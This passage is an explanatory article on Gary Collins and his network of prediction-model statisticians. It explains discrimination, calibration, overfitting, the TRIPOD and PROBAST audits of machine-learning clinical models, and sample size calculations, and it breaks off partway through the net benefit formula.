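# Gary Collins and the Oxford prediction methodology group: students, collaborators and influence on clinical AI

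## Who belongs to the network, and how are its members connected?

Gary Collins is a medical statistician who studies how researchers build, test and report clinical prediction models. He worked at the University of Oxford from 2006 to 2025 and now holds a chair at the University of Birmingham. His regular co-authors on this subject are in Oxford, Birmingham, Utrecht and Leuven. Only a few of them were his doctoral students, and several run their own groups, so "Collins's group" is a poor description of the network.

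### What a prediction model is, and how it can go wrong

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that combines two or more facts about a patient to estimate the chance that the patient has a condition now or will develop it later. The same tests apply whether the model is a regression equation with three terms or a neural network with millions of parameters.

In an invented example, a hospital wants to know which surgical patients will get a wound infection within 30 days. Its statisticians collect the records of 200 past patients, 20 of whom had an infection, and fit a formula that uses age, weight and diabetes. They then try the formula on five new patients. The two who go on to have an infection had predicted risks of 40% and 15%, and the three who stay well had predicted risks of 20%, 10% and 5%.

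Discrimination is how well the predicted risks rank infected patients above uninfected ones. Pairing each infected patient with each uninfected one gives six pairs. The infected patient had the higher predicted risk in five of them (in the exception, the infected patient's risk was 15% and the uninfected patient's was 20%), so the c statistic, also known as the AUC, is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

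Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual infection rates. Five patients are too few to check it. If the hospital finds 100 patients with a predicted risk of about 20% and about 20 of them get an infection, the formula is well calibrated in that range; if 40 do, it understates the risk by half. A model can have a good c statistic and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving all five predictions above would not change the order of the patients, so the c statistic would still be 0.83. But a surgeon who gives extra antibiotics at a predicted risk of 15% or more would then treat only one of the two infected patients instead of both.

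Then there is overfitting. Twenty infections is not many, and if the statisticians try out thirty patient characteristics, a few will line up with infection by luck. A formula that includes those flukes looks good on the original 200 patients and worse on anyone else. Typically its predictions are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low ones too low. Statisticians measure this with the calibration slope. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, a paper with Collins among its authors, obtain it by fitting a logistic regression of what happened on what the model predicted:

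$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{infection}) = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(\hat p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the predicted risk and $b$ is the slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 usually indicates overfitting. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 67%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 19%. Martin and colleagues ran repeated simulations and counted how often the slope fell between 0.9 and 1.1, which suggests how close to 1 these statisticians want it to be.

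Researchers validate a model to find such problems before they affect patients. In internal validation, the hospital tests the formula on the population it came from, for instance by refitting it on random resamples of the 200 records and measuring how much performance drops. In external validation, researchers test the finished formula on other people, such as patients at another hospital, in another country or in a later year. Even a good external result covers only the place and time of the test. Two members of the network, Ben Van Calster and Maarten van Smeden, published *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* with Ewout Steyerberg and Laure Wynants in 2023. Researchers who work on clinical algorithms have cited it, for example in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026), a study of a heart failure algorithm.

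Suppose the hospital publishes its formula. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what the paper must state, including the number of infections, how the statisticians handled missing records, and the formula itself. Researchers who openly report that they had 20 infections, tried thirty characteristics and never tested the result elsewhere could meet every requirement and still have a model that nobody should use. Readers need a risk-of-bias tool to grade the study. This is a set of questions about whether flaws in the design or analysis have distorted the model or its reported performance. For prediction models, the guideline is TRIPOD and the tool is PROBAST. People often confuse them, perhaps because many of the same people wrote both. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) lists Karel Moons, Richard Riley and Collins among PROBAST's authors in its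 references. The tool still depends on the guideline because, as the Oxford statistician Jie Ma explains, readers cannot judge how well a study was done or how useful its model is when important details are missing. Ma's explanation is on the *Jie Ma* page of NDORMS, Oxford's department of orthopaedics, rheumatology and musculoskeletal sciences, where the university's medical statisticians have their centre.

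### Altman's campaign

Doug Altman (1948–2018) brought to Oxford the idea that statisticians should spend their careers auditing other people's papers. *Douglas G Altman*, his BMJ obituary by Matthews, Chalmers and Rothwell, traces his concern to the mid-1970s, when he was a young statistician at St Thomas' Hospital Medical School in London and began to see the misuse of statistics as an ethical matter. By 1982 he was writing that the general standard of statistics in medical journals was poor. His best-known paper, a 1994 BMJ editorial, opens with "We need less research, better research, and research done for the right reasons." He blamed poor research on the pressure to publish, researchers' lack of training, and a medical establishment that tolerated it.

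What Altman (1994), in *The scandal of poor medical research*, had to say about peer review explains a good deal of what his successors did. Many journals used little or no statistical refereeing, he wrote, and even those that made the effort rejected few papers on statistical grounds alone. He likened refereeing to fire fighting. The time would be better spent on teaching, or on joining the research team from the start, but there were too few statisticians to go round. A checklist is one way around that shortage. It costs almost nothing to copy, and an author can use it with no statistician in the room. (It also cannot do the analysis for anybody, which is a limit that the whole later programme has had to live with.)

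Altman moved his group from London to Oxford in 1995 and founded the Centre for Statistics in Medicine (CSM) there. The first CONSORT guideline, for reporting randomised trials, appeared the next year, and Altman became the leading advocate of reporting guidelines. In 2006 he founded the EQUATOR Network, an international body that develops, collects and promotes them. EQUATOR Network's *what we do and how we are organised* dates the organisation from its launch in 2008. He also worked on REMARK, a guideline for studies of whether tumour markers predict the course of a cancer, a subject close to Collins's own. Altman still did not think the problem was under control. Matthews and colleagues recall that near the end of his life he was talking of a sequel to the 1994 paper, with the working title "The continuing scandal of bad medical research".

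### Collins at Oxford, and after

Collins received his doctorate in mathematical statistics from Exeter in 2000 and moved to Oxford in 2006, the year Altman founded EQUATOR. The University of Birmingham's *Professor Gary S. Collins* page describes him as working alongside Altman, which makes Altman a senior colleague rather than his doctoral supervisor. According to the university's *Gary Collins* research profile, Collins began the initiative that became TRIPOD in 2010 with Altman, Moons and Hans Reitsma. Oxford made him a professor in 2016. Collins took over EQUATOR's work in the UK in 2018, the year Altman died.

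Sallie Lamb was the director of CSM when Altman died in June 2018, according to the University of Oxford's tribute. Collins succeeded her and was director in March 2024, when NDORMS's *Latest news from CSM* reported that the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), the main public funder of health research in England, had named him a Senior Investigator. In late 2025 the University of Birmingham announced him as one of 13 new anniversary fellows and chairs. He kept an honorary professorship in his old Oxford department and is accepting doctoral students at Birmingham.

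The centre continues in Oxford, but most of its work was never about prediction models. It houses a clinical trials unit, which has more than 80 current trials according to NDORMS's *Statistics expertise for medical and healthcare research*, and much of its recent news concerns vaccine safety, drug use and the after-effects of COVID-19. Only a handful of its people worked on prediction. EQUATOR's UK office has split in two. According to the EQUATOR Network's *UK EQUATOR Centre* page, Collins runs the website and the library of guidelines from Birmingham, while Oxford keeps the training centre. The Oxford staff are Jennifer de Beyer, who teaches scientific writing; James Harwood, who studies why researchers do not follow reporting guidelines; and Paula Dhiman, the only prediction-model statistician of the three and the person who most clearly carries on the prediction work in Oxford.

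### Students, staff and colleagues

Dhiman trained at Nottingham rather than under Collins. In her doctorate, which she took in 2015, she examined how to decide whether a new risk factor is worth adding to an established prediction model, partly on grounds of cost-effectiveness. Any influence Collins had on her work came later, as a senior colleague. On the University of Oxford's *Paula Dhiman* page, she describes joining the UK EQUATOR Centre in 2017 as a postdoctoral researcher in meta-research, the study of how research is done, and then developing her own portfolio. It includes sample size guidance for cancer models that use machine learning, funded by Cancer Research UK, and a reporting guideline for the protocols of prediction studies. A second University of Oxford page lists her as an associate professor.

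Two library records together establish that Garrett Bullock was a student of Collins. Oxford's entry for Bullock's thesis, *An epidemiological study of health, injury, and long term outcomes* (2021), lists three supervisors by department but not by name, one of them at the Centre for Statistics in Medicine. The Jio Institute's catalogue entry for the thesis names Stephanie Filbay, Collins and Nigel Arden alongside Bullock, and Collins was the one at the Centre. *Persistent joint pain and arm function in former baseball players* (Bullock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) lists the same three last, where supervisors usually appear.

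Bullock had been a professional baseball player and was a physical therapist, and the thesis is about injuries to pitchers. Its main part is a model that predicts shoulder and elbow injuries, developed on a ten-year cohort of professional pitchers. The thesis uses the network's vocabulary throughout. Bullock validated the model internally, reported good discrimination and excellent calibration, and found that it had a higher net benefit (injuries correctly anticipated, less a penalty for false alarms) than current practice. A separate chapter reports that injuries fell by 33% after a programme of risk profiling and education. That figure comes from an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before and after a change, so something else that changed at the same time could account for part of the fall. The injury model had not yet been validated externally, so it was not known whether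 it works for other players or levels of the game, and Bullock lists this as future work.

Bullock is now an assistant professor at Wake Forest School of Medicine in North Carolina and still publishes with Collins. Their joint papers, listed on the school's *Garrett S. Bullock* page, include some in which they urge sports scientists to share their data and models, and one on what is lost when a team uses a cut-off to sort athletes into "high risk" and "low risk". Bullock is probably the clearest example of a student taking the Oxford group's practices into a field that had little contact with them.

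A second thesis fits the same pattern. The record for A. K. Clift's *Development and evaluation of clinical prediction models* (2023) lists five supervisors, one of whom has the same ORCID number, a personal identifier for researchers, as Collins has on a paper with Moons and colleagues. Clift used a large English primary care database to build models of the ten-year risk of getting breast cancer and of dying from it, some by regression and some by machine learning. To compare them fairly, Clift used internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one part of the data, such as a region, develops the model on the rest, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. Because there were five supervisors, Collins should not get too much of the credit.

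João Matos is a current doctoral student, based jointly in Sara Khalid's Planetary Health Informatics group and at the Centre for Statistics in Medicine under Collins, according to NDORMS's *João Matos* page. Matos started in bioengineering in Porto, went on to MIT and Duke, and now works on fairness, roughly whether a model serves different groups of patients equally well.

Jie Ma and Biruk Tsegaye, who also appear on many of the papers, are staff, not students. Ma joined the centre as a medical statistician in 2015 after a master's degree at University College London, with a dissertation on choosing the shrinkage parameter in penalised regression, which controls how strongly a model's coefficients are pulled towards zero to counter overfitting. Tsegaye, who first qualified as a veterinary doctor, arrived in December 2022 and has worked mainly on reviews of sample size, according to NDORMS's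 *Biruk Tsegaye* page. Both have published with Collins since he left. They are listed first on a 2026 review of cancer prediction models, with Riley, Dhiman and Collins listed last.

### The peers

Karel Moons, who works at the Julius Centre in Utrecht, has contributed as much to the standards as Collins has. He helped to found TRIPOD and led the long document that explains it item by item. NDORMS's *Gary Collins* page, in its list of joint papers, names him as first author of CHARMS (2014), a checklist for reviewing prediction studies. NDORMS's *Paula Dhiman* page shows that he led PROBAST+AI, the 2025 update of the risk-of-bias tool. Roughly, Collins has led the work on how to report models, and Moons the work on how to appraise them.

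Maarten van Smeden, also in Utrecht, and Ben Van Calster, in Leuven, have paid close attention to what performance figures mean. They co-wrote the article on validation and have written together for STRATOS, an international initiative that produces guidance on analyzing observational studies and that Collins used to co-chair. Van Calster also co-authored Matos's fairness papers.

Richard Riley came to prediction models from research on combining the results of many studies of prognostic markers, the subject of his 2006 doctorate at Leicester. His main contribution is a set of calculations for how many patients a study needs, in place of the old rules of thumb. According to the University of Birmingham's *Professor Richard Riley* page, he leads his own team of statisticians, co-leads PROGRESS, an initiative to raise the standard of prognosis research, and sits on TRIPOD's steering committee.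 He was previously at Keele, where he still runs courses. He and Collins had been co-authors for years before 2025. They are now in the same department, which is probably a better guide to where the network is centred today than the honorary title in Oxford.

Nearly everyone named here co-authored one paper, the first part of a guide to evaluating prediction models that the BMJ published in January 2024. Its 13 authors include Collins, Dhiman, Ma, Bullock, Moons, van Smeden, Van Calster and Riley. Apart from Collins himself, these are one of his former students, two Oxford colleagues and four peers from elsewhere.

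### The editorial posts

Several of these people also help decide which papers journals publish. Altman was the BMJ's chief statistical adviser for more than 20 years. Riley is now chief statistics editor of the BMJ and of its sister journal *BMJ Medicine*. Collins is a statistics editor at the BMJ and the founding editor-in-chief of *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research*, a journal devoted to this kind of study. Dhiman reviews for that journal.

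The editorial posts allow the network's statisticians to object to a paper before it appears. In 1994, Altman thought many journals had little or no such scrutiny. The network also often publishes in journals where its members hold posts. The BMJ published the 2024 guide and, that April, TRIPOD+AI, and *Diagnostic and Prognostic Research* has published sample size papers by Riley and Collins. This is not improper, since editors often publish in their own journals and normally take no part in the decision. But the group's guidance in the BMJ is weaker evidence of outside approval than the same guidance would be in a journal where no member holds a post.

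## What did the group find when it examined published machine-learning models?

Between 2019 and 2023, members of the network published several audits of medical papers that used machine learning. The audited papers date from 2016 to 2019, so the results describe the literature of that period. In Oxford, Paula Dhiman, Jie Ma and Garrett Bullock read papers on cancer, with help from Benjamin Speich in Basel and Constanza Andaur Navarro in Utrecht. Andaur Navarro led a parallel audit covering every field of medicine, and Dhiman and Ma helped read the papers for it. Collins, Moons and Riley co-authored both audits, so neither is an independent check on the other.

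### How an audit works

*Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) covers 152 models from 62 papers. The team searched two databases of medical papers for work from 1 January to 5 September 2019 that mentioned machine learning, cancer and prediction, and found 2,922 papers. Two people excluded 2,729 after reading the titles and abstracts, and another 131 were excluded after the full texts were read. Dhiman read all 62 remaining papers, one of the other four reviewers read each paper separately, and Collins settled disagreements.

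The group included papers that used logistic regression only if their authors called it machine learning, so 42 of the 152 models are regressions. The Utrecht team excluded any paper that used only regression, whatever its authors called it. Both teams left out systems that analyse medical images, so their figures apply to models built on data that fits in a table, such as age, tumour stage and blood results.

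The reviewers then scored each paper against the TRIPOD reporting guideline, which has 22 items divided into 37 parts. A paper's score is the share of the applicable parts that it reports. At most 30 parts apply to a paper that develops a model without testing it elsewhere.

Scoring for bias takes more judgement. PROBAST, published in 2019, has 20 questions in four domains: two on the participants, three on the predictors, six on the outcome and nine on the analysis. Reviewers answer each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", then rate each domain as low, high or unclear risk. One "no" does not oblige them to rate a domain as high risk, but one high-risk domain makes the whole model high risk. A model is low risk only if all four domains are low risk.

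Even if the invented hospital from earlier, with its 20 infections and 30 patient characteristics, had perfect records and a sound definition of infection, its model would still get a "no" for having too few patients with the outcome. It would probably then be rated at high risk of bias for its analysis, and therefore overall.

### The cancer papers

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of prognostic clinical prediction models based on machine learning methods*, found that the median paper reported 41% of TRIPOD items and the best one 67%. Most papers discussed their study's limitations, but only ten of the 62 contained enough information for someone else to calculate a new patient's risk. Only two presented the model in full, although logistic regression, whose equation often fits on a few lines, was one of the most common methods. Forty-seven papers reported discrimination and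 11 reported calibration. In most cases, then, a reader could find out how well a model ranked patients but not whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% went on to have the outcome.

The models had a median of 647 patients and 195 events, meaning patients who had the outcome. Researchers need more events when they try out more predictors, so the reviewers calculated the number of events per predictor. The median was 8 for regression models, 3.4 for methods such as neural networks and single decision trees, and 1.7 for ensembles, which combine many models. (The invented hospital would have 0.67.) The more flexible methods had fewer events per predictor, even though they need more data to avoid overfitting. The reviewers could calculate this ratio for only 65 models, ten of them ensembles, so the order matters more than the exact numbers. Five papers gave a reason for their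 sample size, and Dhiman and colleagues considered all five reasons flawed.

Missing data was another weak point. In 30 of the 62 papers, the researchers analysed only patients with complete records, and in 26 of those they had made complete records a requirement for inclusion. Twelve papers gave the number of patients excluded this way. The median was 11% and the highest was 58%. Patients with incomplete records often differ from the rest (they may have been too ill for a test, or too well to need one), so a model built without them may not suit the patients seen in a clinic.

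The most common way of testing a model was to split the data at random, build on one part and test on the other. If the invented hospital built its model on 70% of its records, it would have about 14 infections to build on and six to test on, too few to do either well. Resampling uses all the records for both building and testing. In four papers on rare outcomes, the researchers also changed the mix of patients, by adding copied or synthetic cases of the rarer group or by discarding some of the more common one. A model trained on data in which half the patients have an infection will greatly overstate the risk in a hospital where a tenth do. The AUC may not show this problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. A calibration plot would show it, but none of the four teams made one.

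*Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) rated 128 of the 152 models (84%) at high risk of bias, 17 at unclear risk and seven at low risk. Regressions did no better than neural networks or ensembles. The median model was at high risk in only one domain, usually the analysis, where 81% of models were rated high risk. The typical cancer paper therefore had acceptable patients and a sensible outcome but a flawed analysis. Such flaws are perhaps the easiest to fix, because a team can redo an analysis without recruiting anybody, unless the problem is too few events. Of the 37 external tests of the models, the reviewers rated 19 at high risk and 17 as unclear, the latter mostly because the papers left out information needed to judge them.

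### The rest of medicine

The Utrecht search returned 24,814 papers, too many to read, so the team screened a random tenth and included 152 studies. (The match with Oxford's 152 models is a coincidence.) Those studies contained 1,429 models. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) rated one model per study for bias, choosing the one its authors recommended or, failing that, the most accurate. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022) scored the reporting of the first machine-learning model in each paper's methods section.

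| | Oxford: cancer | Utrecht: all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 62 | 152 |
| Publication dates | January to September 2019 | 2018 and 2019 |
| Median share of TRIPOD items reported | 41% | 38.7% |
| Papers reporting calibration | 18% | 12.5% |
| Models with fewer than 10 events per predictor | 51% | 56% |
| Models with poor handling of missing data | 46% | 41% |
| Models at high risk of bias | 84% | 88% |

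The figures in the two columns are close, so cancer research does not seem to have been unusually bad. The Utrecht sample also included diagnostic models, which estimate whether a patient has a condition now. Of these, 97% were at high risk of bias, compared with 82% of the prognostic models. In a later paper from the same project, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023) found no calibration measure for 494 of 522 models.

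### Strong words

After finding that many of the models were weak, the Oxford reviewers returned to the same 62 papers to see how the authors described them. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, found that 35 papers used a word such as "novel", "accurate" or "superior" that the evidence did not support. In 15, the analyses in the results differed from those described in the methods section, usually because the authors had added some. None of the 62 had an available protocol, so nobody could check what the researchers had planned before they saw the data.

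In 32 papers, researchers compared their model with one or more that others had published, and in 19 they declared their own better. Only one team had run both models on the same patients. The others compared their own AUC with the one in the older paper, even though AUC depends partly on which patients a model is tested on. In 11 papers, researchers recommended clinical use as the next step. None of these 11 teams had examined whether the model would improve decisions, and only three had checked calibration.

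Results from the Utrecht sample support the same conclusion. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) identified 21 abstracts that recommended a model for daily practice. Twenty of the 21 models had never been externally validated.

This audit relied more on judgement than the others. There was no established method for detecting overinterpretation in prediction studies, so the Oxford team adapted one from research on single prognostic factors, and whether "accurate" is justified in a given sentence is partly subjective. The reviewers also used strong language themselves, describing the field as having "much hype but little gain". They expected overinterpretation to have got worse since 2019 but had no data on this.

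### Machine learning against regression

Many of the disputed claims were that machine learning had beaten logistic regression. Ma, Collins and Van Calster had already examined such claims in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma et al., 2019). The review covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had tried both methods on the same problem, yielding 282 comparisons of AUC. For each comparison, the reviewers asked whether the validation was sound and whether researchers had treated both methods alike in four ways: the predictors available, the screening of variables, the handling of continuous variables, and any correction for a rare outcome. They rated a comparison at high risk of bias if any of the five answers was "unfair" or "unclear".

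An AUC cannot go above 1, so a gain from 0.95 to 0.97 is harder to get than one from 0.65 to 0.67. To allow for this, the reviewers measured the difference on the logit scale:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{AUC}_{\text{machine learning}}) - \text{logit}(\text{AUC}_{\text{regression}})$$

In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, $\Delta$ averaged 0.34 in favour of machine learning. For a regression model with an AUC of 0.75, this corresponds to a machine-learning AUC of about 0.81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average was 0.00.

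The most likely explanation is leakage. In 48 of the 71 studies, validation was biased or unclear for at least one method, often because researchers had tuned a model or chosen its variables using the same patients they later tested it on. Flexible methods benefit more from this than rigid ones do. However, the fair and unfair comparisons came from different studies on different diseases, so other explanations are possible.

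The title is stronger than the result, however. The 95% confidence interval around that 0.00 runs from −0.18 to 0.18, so with regression at 0.75, machine learning could on average be anywhere between roughly 0.71 and 0.78. Christodoulou and colleagues were more careful in the abstract, where they reported no evidence of superior performance. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, and only three of the 26 that used neural networks had more than one hidden layer, so the findings don't apply to deep learning with images or with millions of records.

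At least one later article got the finding backwards. *COVID-19 Prognostic Models*, a debate between the two approaches, presents machine learning's better performance in comparisons at high risk of bias as a potential advantage of the algorithms. It seems to treat "risk of bias" as a difficulty in the data that the algorithms overcome, but the term refers to the risk that the comparison was unfair.

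More recent reviews of single conditions are small and do not agree. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict which stroke patients will do badly even though surgeons reopen the blocked artery. The mean AUC was 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine-learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, which covers leaks after stomach cancer surgery, machine learning scored higher on external data, 0.85 to 0.78. That comparison rests on two machine-learning studies and four regressions, and the difference could be due to chance. In *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to stop comparing the two methods and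 focus on the quality of their data, which is sensible advice for datasets with 19 predictors.

### Covid-19

Researchers published many prediction models during the pandemic, and Wynants, Van Calster, Collins, Riley and others tracked them in a living review, which they update as new studies appear. The BMJ published the first version in 2020. According to Andaur Navarro and colleagues, all 57 machine-learning studies in that version were at high risk of bias, for familiar reasons: too few patients, no calibration and a random split for validation.

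Reporting was no better. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* covers 53 studies. Average adherence to the TRIPOD reporting guidelines was 38% for conventional models and 28% for machine-learning models. The gap is hard to interpret because some of it may come from the change of checklist. The reviewers scored conventional models against the original TRIPOD and machine-learning models against its 2024 replacement, which has different requirements.

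### A registry and four thousand models

The newest audit suggests that machine learning was not the underlying cause of the problems. *A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology: is this SEERious research?* (Collins, Dhiman and Tsegaye, preprint, March 2026) examined models built on SEER, a cancer registry that covers almost half of the US population and is widely available to researchers. The reviewers found 436 such studies from just over seven months of 2023. Most used Cox regression, a standard method for survival times from the 1970s, and most presented the result as a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points.

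The first author was at a Chinese institution in 94% of the SEER studies. Using another country's data is acceptable, but a model built on American patients needs testing on Chinese patients before anybody in China relies on it. Only 22% of the Chinese teams did such a test, and just 3% named the country where they meant the model to be used. In 87% of the studies overall, the authors did not discuss whether SEER suited their purpose. A wider search found more than 4,000 SEER models over ten years, with the annual number rising from 37 in 2016 to over 700 in 2023.

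SEER data may well be unsuitable for predicting survival. *Machine learning nomograms for gastric cancer* (Naseri, Antikchi and Neamatzadeh, 2026), by three clinicians in Iran who took no part in the Oxford audits, points out that SEER misses about a third of the patients who had chemotherapy and does not record which drugs the others got. Survival is hard to model without knowing who was treated.

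Collins and colleagues go further and say that many of the studies look like research done only to improve a CV. The formulaic papers and the steep growth are consistent with that, but nobody can establish a motive from abstracts and methods sections, and the reviewers did not interview any authors.

### Auditors grading by their own rules

Collins and Moons helped to write TRIPOD and PROBAST, then used them to assess other researchers' studies. When the audits concluded that researchers needed new guidance, the two were preparing new versions of both tools for machine learning. A researcher whose study was rated poorly might fairly object that they had a stake in that conclusion.

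The objection is weak against the simplest findings. Whether a paper contains a calibration plot, or enough information to calculate a patient's risk, does not depend on who wrote the checklist, and the Oxford team posted its ratings of every paper online. The objection is stronger against the overall percentages. The Utrecht team gave a paper credit for a TRIPOD item only if the paper reported every part of it. So although 91% of the papers described their internal validation, only 14.5% got credit for the item that includes it, which also covers predictor selection and model building. Adherence of 39% therefore doesn't quite mean that 61% of the information was missing.

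PROBAST relies more on the reader's judgement. In the paper on bias in cancer models, Dhiman and colleagues describe how pairs of reviewers settled their disagreements, but not how often they disagreed. Comparing the two audits suggests that readers can answer the same question differently. One question is whether the researchers evaluated the right measures of performance, which in practice mostly means discrimination and calibration. Calibration was missing from more than 80% of the papers in both samples. Yet the Oxford reviewers answered "no" for 57% of models and "no information" for 24%, while the Utrecht figures were 30% and 60%. When a paper didn't report calibration, one team seems to have tended to answer "no" and the other "no information". This is only a hint, because the teams reviewed different papers, and their overall ratings were similar.

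Other reviewers who applied similar standards reached similar conclusions. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite two reviews of emergency-department models, neither with an author from the network, in which 20 of 23 and 22 of 25 studies were at high risk of bias. In *Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care*, nine of 15 studies were rated high risk on PROBAST and the other six unclear. This agreement makes it unlikely that Collins and his colleagues applied the standards too harshly, but it can't show that the standards themselves are right, since reviewers using the same flawed standards could all make the same errors.

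If PROBAST works, models rated high-risk should lose more performance on new patients than models rated low-risk. The cancer audit could not test this because only seven of its 152 models were rated low-risk. A rating that nearly every model shares also gives a hospital little help in choosing between them. The 2019 comparison offers some indirect support for PROBAST, since unfair tests were associated with bigger claims for machine learning, but its reviewers used their own five questions instead of PROBAST's.

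In the cancer papers, however, Dhiman and colleagues found that the AUC was only slightly lower on outside data, with a median drop of 0.02 across the 11 models that had both figures. This sample is probably flattering, because the models' authors chose to publish both results. Overfitting can also spoil a model's calibration while barely changing its AUC, and 51 of the 62 papers had no calibration results.

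## What methods did the collaborators devise for building and testing models?

Reviewers who criticize a study for having too few patients should be able to say how many it needed. For years the usual answer was ten patients with the outcome for every variable in the model. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), including van Smeden, Moons and Collins, proposed a replacement in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* and admitted that they had used the old rule themselves.

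### The rule of ten and its replacement

The rule of ten events per variable comes from simulation studies of the 1990s, which dealt more with the bias and precision of regression coefficients than with the accuracy of predicted risks. Other statisticians have since argued for fewer than ten, or for 15, 20 or 50. The count should also be of terms in the equation rather than variables, because one variable can need several terms. Tumour grade with three levels takes two, and age takes at least two if its effect isn't a straight line. Terms that researchers try and then drop count as well.

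The main objection is that no single number can be right. The number of patients a study needs also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors predict it. Riley, who led this work, therefore replaced the rule with several calculations, and researchers take the largest answer. The one that targets overfitting is

$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

Here $P$ is the number of candidate terms. $S$ is the factor the coefficients would have to be multiplied by to undo the overfitting, and Riley and colleagues aim for at least 0.9. $R^2$ is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the model explains. For a yes-or-no outcome it can't reach 1. Its maximum is 0.71 if 30% of patients have the outcome and 0.48 if 10% do.

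A useless term still improves a regression's fit to its own data, by about 1 on average on the likelihood ratio statistic, so $P$ useless terms improve it by about $P$. To keep overfitting to 10%, the whole model has to improve the fit by ten times that much. With 20 terms and an expected R² of 0.1, $\ln(1 - 0.111)$ is −0.1178, and the formula gives $n$ as 20/0.01178, or 1,698 people. The model then improves the fit by 200, of which 20 is due to chance. If 30% of these people have the outcome, there are 25.5 events per term. The rule of ten would require only 667 people.

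With the same R² of 0.1, the invented hospital from earlier would need about 2,550 patients for its thirty characteristics. Its 200 patients are enough for two. Since a tenth of its patients get an infection, 2,550 patients would provide 8.5 infections per characteristic, so the rule of ten slightly overestimates the number needed here. But an R² of 0.1 is optimistic when the maximum is 0.48, and at 0.05 the hospital would need about 5,250 patients. Riley and colleagues tell researchers to guess low because the required sample size depends heavily on R², which they have to guess from earlier models.

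The other calculations for a yes-or-no outcome usually matter less. One ensures that the study can estimate the overall risk to within 5 percentage points, which takes only 139 people when the risk is 10%. Another, contributed by Van Smeden, limits the average error in individual predicted risks. Keeping that error to 5 points takes 461 people when the model has ten terms and the risk is 30%. The last limits how much better the model fits the data used to build it than it would fit new data.

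Riley and colleagues caution that penalised regression, which shrinks a model's coefficients automatically, does not reliably solve the problems of a small dataset, because it must estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same data. That estimate tends to be too low when a model looks excellent by chance, so the method is least reliable when researchers most need the correction.

### From a formula to a simulation

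The formula assumes an ordinary regression and controls overfitting only on average, so an unlucky dataset of the right size can still produce a poor model. Riley, Whittle and colleagues address both problems by simulation in *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a clinical prediction model*, a 2025 preprint that became a journal article in 2026. Researchers choose a reference model, which they treat as the truth, and a real or synthetic dataset with the right mix of patients. They generate a study of, say, 500 people, build a model from it using their planned method, and apply that model to the whole population. Repeating this thousands of times shows how far such models usually fall short of the reference, and how often they fall far short. Researchers then try other sizes and might choose the smallest study that gives a 90% chance of a calibration slope between 0.9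 and 1.1, or a 90% chance of losing less than 0.025 from the c statistic.

Riley and colleagues used simulation to estimate the sample size needed to predict complications of pre-eclampsia with several kinds of logistic regression and with random forests, which average many decision trees. The required sample size depended on the method and on which aspect of performance they wanted to protect. If the reference model is a regression equation, the simulation can show how much more data a machine learning method such as a random forest needs, but not what it might gain from patterns that a regression would miss.

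Another team, Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), presents a software package for the same purpose, pmsims, in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation* (2026) describes how the package searches for the right sample size without simulating every candidate. Martin and colleagues have extended the approach to studies with missing data.

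The group has no general formula for how much data machine learning methods need. In their 2025 review, *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, Collins, Chester-Jones, Tsegaye, Dhiman, Matos and colleagues expect these methods to need more data than regression, though how much more depends on the algorithm. They suggest simulation and learning curves, in which the model is trained on growing portions of the data to see whether its performance levels off.

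### Good ranking, bad risks

Van Calster has led the work on how to judge a finished model. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster, Collins and colleagues examined 32 measures. In the paper's 2024 preprint, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, they call four things essential: the c statistic, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the outcome.

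A few of the audited cancer teams rebalanced their data, a practice Collins and colleagues call "fallacious", and the c statistic can miss the large errors this causes. Suppose the hospital drops 160 of its 180 uninfected patients from its data, leaving 20 infected and 20 uninfected. The new formula multiplies everyone's odds of infection by about nine. A patient with a real risk of 10% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a real risk of 20% gets 69%, yet the c statistic barely changes.

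Net benefit puts a price on the error. It is

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{z}{1-z}$$

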